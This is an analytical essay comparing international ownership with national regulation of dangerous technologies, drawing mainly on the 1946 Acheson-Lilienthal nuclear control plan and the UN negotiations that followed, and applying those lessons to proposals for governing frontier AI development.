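# International ownership or national regulation of dangerous technologies: which is easier to govern?

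## What it means to own, operate or regulate a dangerous capability

International ownership and national regulation are two ways of controlling a technology that has both valuable and dangerous uses. Under international ownership, several states, or a body that answers to them, own the plants or materials. Under national regulation, each state supervises the technology within its territory, sometimes with foreign inspectors checking the results. Governments first faced this choice over atomic energy, just after the Second World War. They now face a version of it over artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies train the most capable models in very large data centres.

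People who have studied the nuclear case closely have reached nearly opposite conclusions. In March 1946 a board of American consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, argued that inspecting national programmes could not give security and that an international authority should own and run the dangerous work itself. They set this out in the US Department of State's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Almost sixty years later the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, convened a group of experts on the same subject. Their report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), called inspection and export controls the primary technical barriers to the spread of weapons and treated jointly owned plants as a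 supplement. Unlike Lilienthal's board, the experts had decades of inspections to look back on, and their chairman, Bruno Pellaud, had run the IAEA's inspection department.

The argument over AI is newer and so far mostly concerns who should supervise it. In October 2026 about 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a register of incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A few days earlier, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) argues that rules can constrain the development of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If that is right, AI does not have the problem that made Lilienthal's board give up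 on inspection.

### Two technologies with a double use

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors, and typically to around 90 per cent for bombs. The same centrifuges can produce either, and a plant that has enriched uranium to 4 or 5 per cent has already done roughly three-quarters of the work of reaching 90.

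Plutonium is another route to a bomb. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 that makes up most of the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate chemically from the spent fuel. The separated plutonium can be used in a reactor or in a bomb. So a country with a civilian enrichment or reprocessing plant is closer to being able to build a weapon, even if it doesn't intend to.

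A current AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, chips process enormous quantities of data and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2×10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at about 2×10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold rise. Training at GPT-4's scale requires thousands of specialised AI chips, linked together in a data centre with a large power supply.

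Running a finished model, called inference, is separate from training it. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but users ask for so many answers that inference accounts for most AI computing (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Largely the same chips can do both jobs, so an inspector at a data centre has a problem similar to that of an inspector at an enrichment plant, where permitted and forbidden work use the same machines.

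AI looks easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. Chips are physical objects that a supervisor can count and withhold, and very few firms can make them. Belfield notes that each of the nuclear goods under international export guidelines has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Model weights are harder to control than chips, because a thief can copy them without removing the original and then use the model without repeating the training. Stolen plutonium, by contrast, leaves a gap in the accounts. Training compute is also only a rough proxy for danger, since better algorithms produce more capability from the same number of operations.

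### From national rules to a world monopoly

The possible arrangements differ in how much control states give up. At one end, a state regulates alone. In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required American developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. No foreign body was involved, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 without needing anyone's permission.

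In most countries today, the state builds and runs its own civil nuclear plants, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its accounts of nuclear material and visit the sites. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared a proposed institution for AI to the IAEA in September 2026.

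International licensing goes further, because a state must get permission before it starts. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed this for research reactors. A country would submit its design to the international authority, obtain a licence and lease the fuel, which would remain the authority's property. Similarly, under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its domestic regulation.

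The next step is joint ownership of a plant that its host state runs. Eurodif, a French enrichment company, had foreign partners who shared the cost and received enriched uranium, but the enrichment took place only in France. The step after that is operation by an international staff. At CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, for example, member states pay for the accelerators and the organisation's own employees run them.

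The most extreme arrangement is a full monopoly, which nobody has ever built. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have owned the world's uranium mines, refineries, separation plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and run them with a staff from many nations. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would have broken the law, whatever they planned to do with the uranium.

These arrangements can be combined. Belfield's scheme builds on domestic regulation, adding an international agency to monitor it, a chip agreement to back up the agency, and a joint training project between the United States and its allies.

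### Title, staff and the exclusive right

People discussing "international control" tend to conflate three things that vary independently: who owns a facility, who runs it day to day, and whether anyone else may do the same work.

| Arrangement | Do several states share title? | Does an international staff run it? | May others do the same work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National reactor under IAEA inspection | No | No | Yes |
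| Eurodif | Yes, through shareholdings | No | Yes |
| CERN | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MacAskill's proposed AI project | Yes | No, companies under contract | Not in member countries |
| Atomic Development Authority | Yes | Yes | No |

The AI project in the table is the philosopher William MacAskill's proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) Member states would hold the shares and ban frontier training outside the project, while existing AI companies would do the development. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* describes an even looser arrangement, in which the owner is an American company with shareholders all over the world, including sovereign wealth funds. Foreigners would hold much of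 the stock but would not run the company.

The distinction matters because the best-known arguments for internationalisation depend on different parts of the package. The 1946 claim that any unauthorised mine is a danger signal depends on the exclusive right, and would hold even if the authority hired contractors to dig every mine it owned. The claim that a supervisor must build reactors to understand them depends on operation. Title adds little support to either claim. It gives the owners a share of the proceeds, a say in who receives the product, and a legal claim if somebody takes the plant. The IAEA's experts considered a guaranteed fuel supply in which the agency might hold title to enriched uranium without enriching any itself.

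The legal difficulty also comes mainly from giving multinational plants the exclusive right to enrich uranium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, protects each party's right to peaceful nuclear energy. The experts concluded that an exclusive right would change that bargain. States that only want to build a joint plant can do so under the existing treaty.

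As of December 2026 no international body owns or runs frontier AI training. The nearest thing is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory that seven European states launched with the European Commission on 2 December. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) reports that private partners have committed 800 million euros over five years and that the participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If the chips perform like Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, and reach 40 per cent of their peak speed, the countries' contribution would provide roughly 1.4×10²⁶ operations a year, enough for one training run slightly above the threshold in Biden's order. A consortium of states will be the laboratory's shareholder and the laboratory will hire its own researchers, according to Libnanews'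 *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), but neither legal entity exists yet and work should begin in the second quarter of 2027. The plan does not restrict training by anyone else.

In October 2026, CERN signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral to build an AI model for collider physics, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. The model will learn from simulated particle collisions, so it will be very different from general-purpose frontier systems.

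### Six tests

"Easier to govern" can mean at least six things, and an arrangement may do well on some and badly on others.

*Detection* concerns whether anyone would notice a violation and whether its meaning would be clear. Satellite images might reveal a new building within days, but governments could still argue for a year about what happens inside. Lilienthal's board put great weight on clarity because they thought it far easier to spot an operation that should not exist at all than to catch the misuse of a lawful one.

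*Competence of the supervisor* means whether the people in charge understand the technology. The board feared that an agency with only police duties would soon know too little to recognise a new danger, and that good scientists would not want to work there. The American government had a similar problem with AI, although no international agency was involved. Sastry and colleagues write that before the 2023 order, the government typically heard about new advanced models when the public did.

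*Spread of know-how* refers to whether the arrangement teaches dangerous skills to people who did not have them. Engineers from several countries who work at a joint plant can take what they learn home with them. For AI, the model weights are also a concern, because each additional partner with access is another place they can leak from.

The test of *resistance to seizure* is what happens if the host state seizes the plant. The IAEA's experts describe a host that expels the foreign staff, leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty and carries on alone with the equipment its partners helped to pay for. Owning shares in the plant does not physically prevent this. MacAskill proposes giving the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in the data centres, because half of the data centres would be in the United States.

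*Accountability of the operator* concerns who controls the body that does the dangerous work. A government can fine a company or close it down, but when the operator is itself the public authority, someone else has to be able to do so. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) said that accountability to the United Nations and to individual nations would have to be worked out "with extraordinary care and ingenuity", but left that work to others. MacAskill counts the concentration and abuse of power among the main drawbacks of an international project compared with regulated private companies.

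*Consent of states* is the question of whether governments, including the ones that matter most, will agree. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which calls on the members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. It does not propose any form of ownership. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that twenty-two leaders endorsed it. The leaders of the United States and China were not among them.

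A claim that one arrangement is easier to govern than another means little unless it specifies the test, because the same design choice can improve the result on one test and worsen it on another. A multinational staff makes it harder to divert material without colleagues from other countries noticing, but it also exposes more people to the technology. Eurodif kept enrichment in France, which protected the know-how but left the plant entirely within France's reach. A world monopoly would make any outsider's plant an unmistakable violation, but it would require more of states than any other arrangement and leave almost no one to oversee the operator.

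Consent determines whether an arrangement exists at all, while the other five concern how well it would work once it did. The nuclear record illustrates the difference. The IAEA's experts found that Urenco, the joint enrichment company of Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, had run successfully for decades, but that earlier initiatives for wider multilateral cooperation had produced no tangible results.

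To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a monopoly would catch 90 per cent of violations and inspection 50 per cent, but states have a 10 per cent chance of agreeing on the monopoly and an 80 per cent chance of agreeing on inspection. A government that holds out for the monopoly can expect to catch 9 per cent of violations, against 40 per cent if it settles for inspection. The monopoly is the better choice only if its chance of adoption exceeds 44 per cent. This calculation assumes that states agree on nothing if talks on a monopoly fail. If they would accept inspection afterwards, proposing the monopoly first mainly causes delay, and how much that matters depends on how fast the dangerous programmes are growing.

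## The 1946 argument that inspection of national programmes could not work

Lilienthal's board, which eventually proposed a world monopoly, began by trying to design an inspection system, like most people who had thought seriously about the bomb. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, its members first met on 23 January 1946 and worked on little else for more than seven weeks, visiting the uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) identifies Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, as the main author of the final text. A committee of experts from the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, advised the board on what inspectors would have to do.

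The members unanimously rejected inspection as the sole means of control. They still called it a vital part of any system of control, and they wanted to know what else would have to change before inspectors could do their job.

### Five premises

The board's reasoning is spread over several chapters and mixes physics with politics. Laid out as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. Peaceful and military atomic work share most of their steps, so an inspector of a national plant has to judge what its owners intend.
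2. If only an international body may mine uranium or run the dangerous plants, nobody has to judge intent. The mere existence of a mine or reactor in other hands is the danger signal.
3. Rivalry between nations creates the motive to evade the rules. Internationalising the dangerous work removes the rivalry.
4. A body that only polices will fall behind the science and fail to recruit good people. It must therefore develop the technology as well.
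5. Mass inspection by foreigners is itself a source of friction between states.

The conclusion is that nations should give up the dangerous activities and an international authority should take them over.

These premises are independent of each other. Someone could agree that a police force would fall behind technically, for example, and conclude only that inspectors need a good laboratory. The claim about shared steps is the most secure of the five, but it only describes the problem. The board's technical advisers had told it that every stage between the ore and the weapon needed some control, and that no single checkpoint was reliable enough on its own. A defender of inspection could accept this advice and ask for more inspectors.

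### A mine and a reactor

The case for an exclusive right is easiest to see with uranium ore, the board's first example in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Suppose any nation may mine uranium for peaceful use. An inspector who visits a mine learns very little, because ore for a power station looks the same as ore for a bomb. The inspector has to follow the material through every later stage or find out what the government is planning. If only the authority may mine uranium, a nation that opens a mine has already set off what the board called a "red light", and other governments needn't wait to see where the ore goes.

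Mining is also the first of the many steps that lead to a bomb. One requirement the board set for any plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was that danger signals should come early enough for other nations to respond. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, notes that a danger signal at the mine would meet this requirement well.

The second example was a reactor that makes plutonium. If a treaty let nations run such reactors but forbade them to put the plutonium in bombs, the board thought that no system of inspection could give reasonable security against diversion. It also thought that the prohibition would encourage cheating, since only good faith and the international police would keep each government from making a weapon. If an international agency ran all the reactors instead, a government would give itself away by starting to build its own or by interfering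 with the agency's reactor on its territory.

This part of the argument is persuasive. Police can enforce a ban on carrying knives more easily than a ban on carrying them with bad intentions. But the board tended to confuse knowing what a piece of evidence means with having the evidence.

### What the red light is worth

An invented example helps to separate them. Suppose there is a 2 per cent prior chance that a state is violating the agreement in a given year, and that 60 per cent of violations produce suspicious evidence. Suppose also that innocent activity produces the same evidence 5 per cent of the time, because peaceful mines and reactors look like military ones.

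Suppose there are 200 violations in 10,000 cases, each covering one state for one year. Suspicious evidence appears in 120 of the violations and in 490 of the 9,800 innocent cases, so only 120 of the 610 alarms, or about 20 per cent, are real. Giving an international body the exclusive right to the dangerous activity removes most of the innocent explanations for such evidence. If this cuts the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.2 per cent, there are only about 20 false alarms, and about 86 per cent of all alarms are real.

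| In 10,000 invented cases | National plants under inspection | Exclusive right |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that produce evidence | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Innocent cases that produce the same evidence | 490 | About 20 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | About 20% | About 86% |
| Violations that nobody notices | 80 | 80 |

The rule makes a discovery clearer, but the chance of discovery is still 60 per cent, so 80 violations go unnoticed under either rule. It also does almost nothing to help a government that has seen no evidence decide whether to relax, because that government should put the chance of a violation at a little over 0.8 per cent either way.

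A government responding to an alarm can mistakenly confront an innocent state or ignore a guilty one. If the chance that the alarm reflects a real violation is 20 per cent, acting makes sense only if ignoring a real violation would be at least four times as bad as confronting an innocent state. At 86 per cent, acting makes sense even if ignoring a violation would be only a sixth as bad. This large difference is the best argument for the exclusive right. Where innocent enrichment plants are common, a government that would rather avoid a quarrel can always hope that the suspicious plant is innocent too.

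John Hancock, a member of the American delegation to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that clear evidence of a violation would be enough to make countries act. Oppenheimer told him on 5 April 1946 that Americans would act quickly if a foreign nation broke the agreement, Hancock wrote in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Hancock thought of German and Japanese rearmament before the war. He wrote that everyone had known well what was going on, yet the other countries had failed to prepare. He doubted that official confirmation of the rearmament would have taken the United States to war, and he called this the crux of the issue.

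Hancock had a point, because governments in his example were already nearly certain and a clearer rule would have added little. An exclusive right helps much more when governments hesitate because they are unsure how to interpret the evidence than when they hesitate because acting means war.

The board also claimed that internationalisation would weaken the motive to cheat, which, if true, would lower the 2 per cent in the example, and that the authority's scientists would be better at recognising new dangers, which would raise the 60 per cent.

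### Whether the rivalry would go away

The board considered national rivalry the main difficulty, partly because a government that fears its neighbour is cheating has a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own, even if the neighbour is innocent. Rich uranium deposits also occur in relatively few places, so the board expected nations to compete for them even more fiercely than they competed for oil.

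An exclusive international right to own enrichment plants does deal with one important part of this problem, because no state could then lawfully move closer to a bomb by owning a plant. When a state does have its own plant, its rivals have to take account of that head start whatever the state says about its plans.

It is much less clear that the rivalry itself would disappear, and the board's precautions suggest that its members didn't quite believe it would. They accepted in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the authority could not defend its plants against the country in which they stood, and that a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. So the board proposed to spread plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance". If one country seized the facilities on its territory, the others would have similar facilities on theirs. The board estimated that the aggressor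 would need a year or more to produce enough weapons to have an important influence on a war.

This precaution is sensible, but it assumes that states still fear one another. Governments would presumably watch how many plants their rivals hosted and how quickly each could switch to making weapons. Another drawback is that balancing the plants would spread know-how. In 1946 the American production plants stood at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, in Washington State. To balance them, the authority would have had to build comparable plants in countries that had none, with staff of many nationalities.

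So internationalisation would probably have lowered the 2 per cent, but nobody can estimate by how much. The board wrote as if it would bring the figure close to zero.

### Whether the supervisor must also build

The claim about competence has held up better. The board argued in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that inspectors cannot look intelligently for a device if they have never heard of the principle on which it works. Its example was Oak Ridge, whose separation plants were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. An inspector who knew only those plants would look for enormous buildings. The board thought separation plants would quite probably always be that large, but noted that no law of nature required it, and the small centrifuge plants of later decades showed that it was right. The board wanted the authority to be the first to know of any such advance, and for the same reason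 wanted it to do research on atomic explosives. It also thought good scientists would be hard to recruit as inspectors, because the work would be largely auditing, policing and looking for signs of bad faith.

This argument shows that the supervisor needs a research programme, and perhaps some plants of its own, but not that everyone else must be barred from having them. A body that ran one enrichment plant with a laboratory next door would learn most of what there was to know about enrichment, and could use that knowledge to inspect everybody else's plants.

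Another, cheaper option is to borrow the expertise. Summerscales reports that all IAEA inspectors now train at Los Alamos on instruments for measuring nuclear material, many of which the laboratory developed. Wu observed in 1972 that the agency's inspectors were professional inspectors, not the research scientists the board had imagined. So a body without its own reactors can find and train staff, but it then relies on one member state's laboratory, which an authority with its own development programme would not have to do.

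Another, less discussed advantage of ownership is that an authority can design its own plants to be easy to inspect. The board suggested that the authority might leave some ore deposits in the ground because they were hard to audit, or choose one method of separating isotopes over another because it was simpler to control. An inspector of national plants usually has to work with whatever the owner has built. A strict licensing system could gain some of this benefit by refusing to permit designs that are hard to inspect, and the board proposed something close to this for research reactors.

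### Foreigners in the plant

To show the scale of inspection, the board used the figure of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. Besides reading meters and checking accounts, the inspectors would have to question individuals regardless of rank and keep track of where scientists, many technologists and probably even students were working. They would see industrial secrets. Sooner or later somebody would bribe or threaten an inspector, or accuse somebody else of doing so, and every such incident would become a quarrel between governments. The board thought Americans would find all this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

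The obvious objection is that international operation also brings in foreigners. A plant that needs 300 inspectors presumably needs more than 300 people to run it, and the authority's geologists would keep a permanent right to resurvey any region. The board answered that the foreigners' purpose matters. An engineer who supplies power, or helps a national laboratory with its reactor, is more welcome than someone looking for evidence of bad faith, and learns more.

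That is plausible for reactors but less so for mines, where the authority would displace a local owner. A mining executive warned Bernard Baruch, the head of the American delegation, that an international administration would upset wages, leave people dissatisfied and be very hard to manage because of the different nationalities involved. The executive had an interest in the matter, but the board also conceded that a monopoly over the whole of atomic energy would reproduce, to a lesser degree, the irritation, suspicion and deceit it had found in a system of inspection. The board therefore tried to leave as much as possible in national hands.

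### The safe list and denaturing

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* divides the field by whether an activity helps to solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning that material into a weapon.

| Dangerous, for the authority only | Safe, open to nations and firms |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Radioactive tracers for medicine and research |
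| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors using denatured fuel |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it | Power reactors using denatured fuel, under some supervision |
| Research on atomic explosives | |

Denaturing meant spoiling fuel for use in bombs, while leaving it usable in reactors, by mixing in another isotope of the same element. Because isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, ordinary chemistry could not remove the added isotope. Removing it would take a separation plant similar to those at Oak Ridge, but smaller.

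Time magazine called the board's statement on denaturing the "heart & soul" of its report. Without denaturing, every national power reactor would contain material for bombs, and inspectors would again have to guess what its owners intended. The board estimated that, with denaturing, a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. Even then, the board calculated that about half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly, because the authority would keep the dangerous reactors, which would generate power as well as supply material for the safe ones.

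On 9 April 1946, less than two weeks after *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was published, the State Department released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, on the limits of denaturing. The statement now accompanies the report. The scientists estimated that building separation plants and processing enough denatured material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, or some months if the plants already existed. In some cases, they said, a country could make a weapon from the denatured material as it was, although a far less effective one. They still expected denaturing to help within the larger plan, but said that it could not provide adequate safety by itself.

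Baruch complained that denaturing had inspired false hopes. Wu wrote in 1972 that the principle had still not been demonstrated in practice after 25 years. This is a little harsh for uranium, because reactor fuel that is mostly uranium-238 is denatured in the board's sense, and nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further. But when a plant starts from such fuel, most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb has already been done.

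Relying on denatured fuel is also somewhat circular. The fuel is safe in national hands only as long as no nation has a hidden separation plant. The twelve scientists warned that without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed, it would be unwise to count on even a year's delay. So the part of the plan meant to let nations run reactors under light supervision depended on someone being able to find secret plants.

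The board knew that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move. If a discovery made a safe activity dangerous, the authority would have to take plants away from countries that had built them lawfully, and the board left open how the authority could do that.

### Whether a secret programme could stay hidden

An exclusive right does not by itself reveal violations, so the board also had to explain why somebody would find them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that a secret programme large enough to be a threat would have to cover every step from the mine to the bomb. This would require so many difficult undertakings, many of them hard to conceal, that the programme's existence "should be impossible to hide".

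The first support for this claim was geological. Uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* stated that it occurred in high concentrations only under very special conditions, so the authority would have a relatively limited area to survey and control. This looked reasonable at the time. Summerscales writes that only a few sources were then known to yield ore good enough for weapons, among them Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia and the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, whose ore was typically 65 per cent uranium.

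Fred Searls, a mining engineer on Baruch's delegation, did not believe that anyone could manage all the sources of raw material, and he turned out to be right. Prospectors found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946, and by the 1950s they had found so much that controlling the mines was no longer workable. The board had expected new discoveries, but had counted on the rich deposits being confined to a few kinds of terrain.

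An unauthorised mine would still be an unmistakable violation, but the authority would have far more places to search, so it would miss more unauthorised mines. If the detection rate in the invented example fell from 60 per cent to 20, two alarms in three would still be real, but 160 of the 200 violations would go unnoticed.

Hancock raised a different difficulty about ore. In some places uranium is a by-product of other mining. If that mining mattered to a country's economy, he argued, the country would not accept international ownership. Uranium mining would also be a less reliable warning sign, since miners might be digging up uranium for innocent reasons.

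The second support for the claim was sheer size, and the Soviet programme provides a rough test of it. In 1945 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led American wartime science, estimated that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, thought 20 years was much more likely. Secretary of State James Byrnes told Baruch that the Russians did not seem to know much about atomic energy. Soviet research had resumed in 1944 under an information blackout, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. So several of the best-placed people in Washington badly misjudged a very large programme.

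The test isn't entirely fair to the board, because no international authority existed, no foreign geologists were touring the Urals, and the Soviet Union was almost closed to visitors. Under the plan, the authority's staff would have lived and worked inside the country. But the Soviet case does show that in a closed society, a large programme can't be detected by its size alone. The board needed access as well, though it had hoped to ask for less of it.

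The estimate also included every step from mining onwards. A government that began with licensed reactor fuel could skip mining, refining and much of the enrichment.

### The inspection that would remain

The board still expected the authority to carry out inspections. The authority would survey raw materials systematically and frequently send engineers to licensed power reactors, officially to give advice. If it suspected a secret site that it had no right to enter, the board suggested that it take its evidence to a body such as the International Court. If the judges found the evidence adequate, they might "request" the country to let the authority's staff in.

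That provision is weak in the case that matters most, a hidden plant. An exclusive right does least to uncover this kind of violation, and here the plan fell back on inspection, which required the suspected country's permission.

Conant and Groves, who both sat on the committee to which the board presented its work, saw the problem early. The committee was led by Dean Acheson, then an under-secretary at the State Department. Wu recounts that they feared the board had played down the need for inspection too much and described it too negatively, and that Conant considered freedom of access for inspectors vital. Lilienthal readily agreed to changes, but the report's tone remained negative. Conant and Groves were right about the substance. With an exclusive right, governments know how to interpret what inspectors find, but inspectors still need access to find it.

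Hancock told Acheson that he preferred more inspection to ownership. Acheson replied that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard. Hancock disagreed, and they left the question unresolved. Baruch's team later retreated from outright ownership of the mines to what Baruch called "dominion" over them. Oppenheimer told Hancock in April that he thought even his own plan was entirely incompatible with the existing Russian system, and that the United States should make an honourable proposal and find out whether the Russians were willing to cooperate.

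## What the United Nations negotiations of 1946 to 1949 showed about consent

On 14 June 1946, ten weeks after Oppenheimer told Hancock that the United States should find out whether the Russians would cooperate, Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly had created this body of twelve states in January without a dissenting vote. The commission talked for more than three years and wrote three reports, but produced no treaty. Its records show fairly well how great powers respond when asked to hand a dangerous technology to an international owner, but are much less clear about why the plan was rejected.

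### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept the core of the plan drawn up by Lilienthal's board, but he asked only for "dominion" over raw materials instead of ownership of the mines. The kind of control would depend on the geology and economics of each deposit. As Wu describes the American memoranda that followed, the authority would own all uranium and thorium once it was mined, while nations and firms kept running the mines under its supervision. This weakened the warning signal the board had favoured, because a mine in national hands would no longer be a violation in itself. Inspectors would have to find out whether it had a licence and where its ore went.

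The pressure for this change came from Americans. Representatives of mining companies sought Baruch out to argue against international ownership, and Hancock thought it violated the rights of private enterprise. Baruch was likely to be sympathetic, since he was a financier and had picked most of his delegation from banking. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, suggest that he wanted to preserve the autonomy of private firms in the nuclear industry and that he refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for other people's plan. Either way, Soviet ideology cannot explain why the country that invented the scheme resisted one of the first transfers it would have required of its own citizens.

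Baruch also added a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. His delegation's list of serious violations included possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants, and wilfully interfering with the authority's work. Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's board unanimously opposed sanctions because they thought them unworkable in the political circumstances. General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that other states would accept them.

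The veto clause probably made no practical difference. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a nation broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not it vetoed a resolution. The United States was also not ready to give up its own veto over the use of force in general. It had supported the veto when the powers negotiated the UN Charter because it would not let other countries order American troops into action, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee took the same view in 1948. Yet Baruch made the veto his central demand for the rest of 1946. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official whom Wu cites, concluded that this demand let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason".

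Baruch's remaining addition, the right of inspectors to go where they liked, mattered more. Lilienthal's board had said little about this right, but Baruch insisted on it. The commission's majority then made the demand more explicit in its first report, which called for inspectors to have access within every participating country, "unhindered by national or local authorities".

### A ban first and controls afterwards

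Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June with a proposal that put disarmament first. States would sign a convention outlawing the production and use of atomic weapons and would destroy all existing ones within three months. Each government would pass laws to punish violators on its own territory. A committee would then work out how to ensure compliance. Since only the United States had atomic bombs, it alone would have had to give up weapons it already had in the first step.

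In July Gromyko told the commission that his government could not accept the American proposals, as a whole or in part. He found international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and predicted that an agency with managerial control would interfere in states' internal affairs and end up deciding matters that belonged to them alone. The worry had some basis, because an authority that ran a country's reactors would have influenced where industry went and how much power it had. Soviet officials also expected the Americans to dominate any such body. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought that an international agency would in reality probably be American.

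But Gromyko also objected to inspection. He told a committee in July 1946 that the inspection Baruch proposed could not be reconciled with state sovereignty, and that the only real method of control was the cooperation of the United Nations.

To break the deadlock, the commission asked its scientists whether effective control was possible at all. They reported in the autumn that they had found no technical reason why it should not be. The majority adopted their conclusions, starting with the unique role of uranium and thorium, in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946). The Soviet member called the conclusions "hypothetical and conditional", because most of the information behind them came from the United States and was incomplete. His objection had some merit, but more physics would have done little to end the deadlock,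 because the scientists had considered only what control required technically and left others to judge whether any government would accept it.

The Soviet position had moved a little by June 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed an international control commission whose inspectors would periodically visit declared mines and plants and check the accounts of atomic materials. Governments would send the commission reports, and it could make recommendations to them. It would not own or manage anything, and its inspectors could not live in the countries they inspected. The Soviet Union also proposed that the commission decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bechhoefer thought the other delegations could have explored this phrase, because doing so would have moved the argument from the veto to the commission's ordinary powers, which were much less sensitive.

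American officials thought the Soviet offer was mostly about bookkeeping, and the commission's majority complained that it virtually ignored undeclared plants. The abstract of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947) gives a slightly more generous account, in which the Soviet proposals also covered investigations when someone had violated the weapons ban. Those investigations would help only if someone else had already found grounds for suspicion, because inspectors making scheduled visits to declared plants would not find a hidden one.

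### Ownership as a trust

In September 1947 the commission's majority answered some of the objections in a second, much more detailed report. The majority still held that neither nations nor individuals could safely have property rights over source materials, nuclear fuel or dangerous plants, but it tried to describe an owner that a suspicious government could accept.

The agency would hold its property in trust for all the signatory states jointly. An ordinary owner can sell, move or close a plant, but the treaty would closely control the agency's power to do so. The agency would also have to agree with each country on where to put facilities and what to pay for raw materials. So the agency would hold title and run the dangerous plants, while the states would keep the most important decisions for themselves by writing them into the treaty in advance.

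The 1947 proposals took the same approach to seizure. Lilienthal's board had hoped for a "strategic balance" in the placing of plants and stockpiles, and the proposals made this a requirement. The treaty itself would set out how to distribute production plants, stockpiles and facilities that used nuclear fuel, so that an aggressor would gain as little military advantage as possible by seizing them. The majority refused to let the agency set this policy, arguing that it affected world security.

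A distribution fixed by treaty is slow to change, although it is easy to see why governments wanted to set it themselves. Suppose that ten countries each get a tenth of the capacity, and a few years later one of them discovers how to enrich uranium twice as fast in the same building. That country now has almost a fifth of the effective capacity, and the agency cannot set a new balance until the parties renegotiate. A more basic problem is that a balance among ten countries does not balance two blocs if eight of the ten belong to one of them, and in 1947 the Soviet Union was in the smaller bloc.

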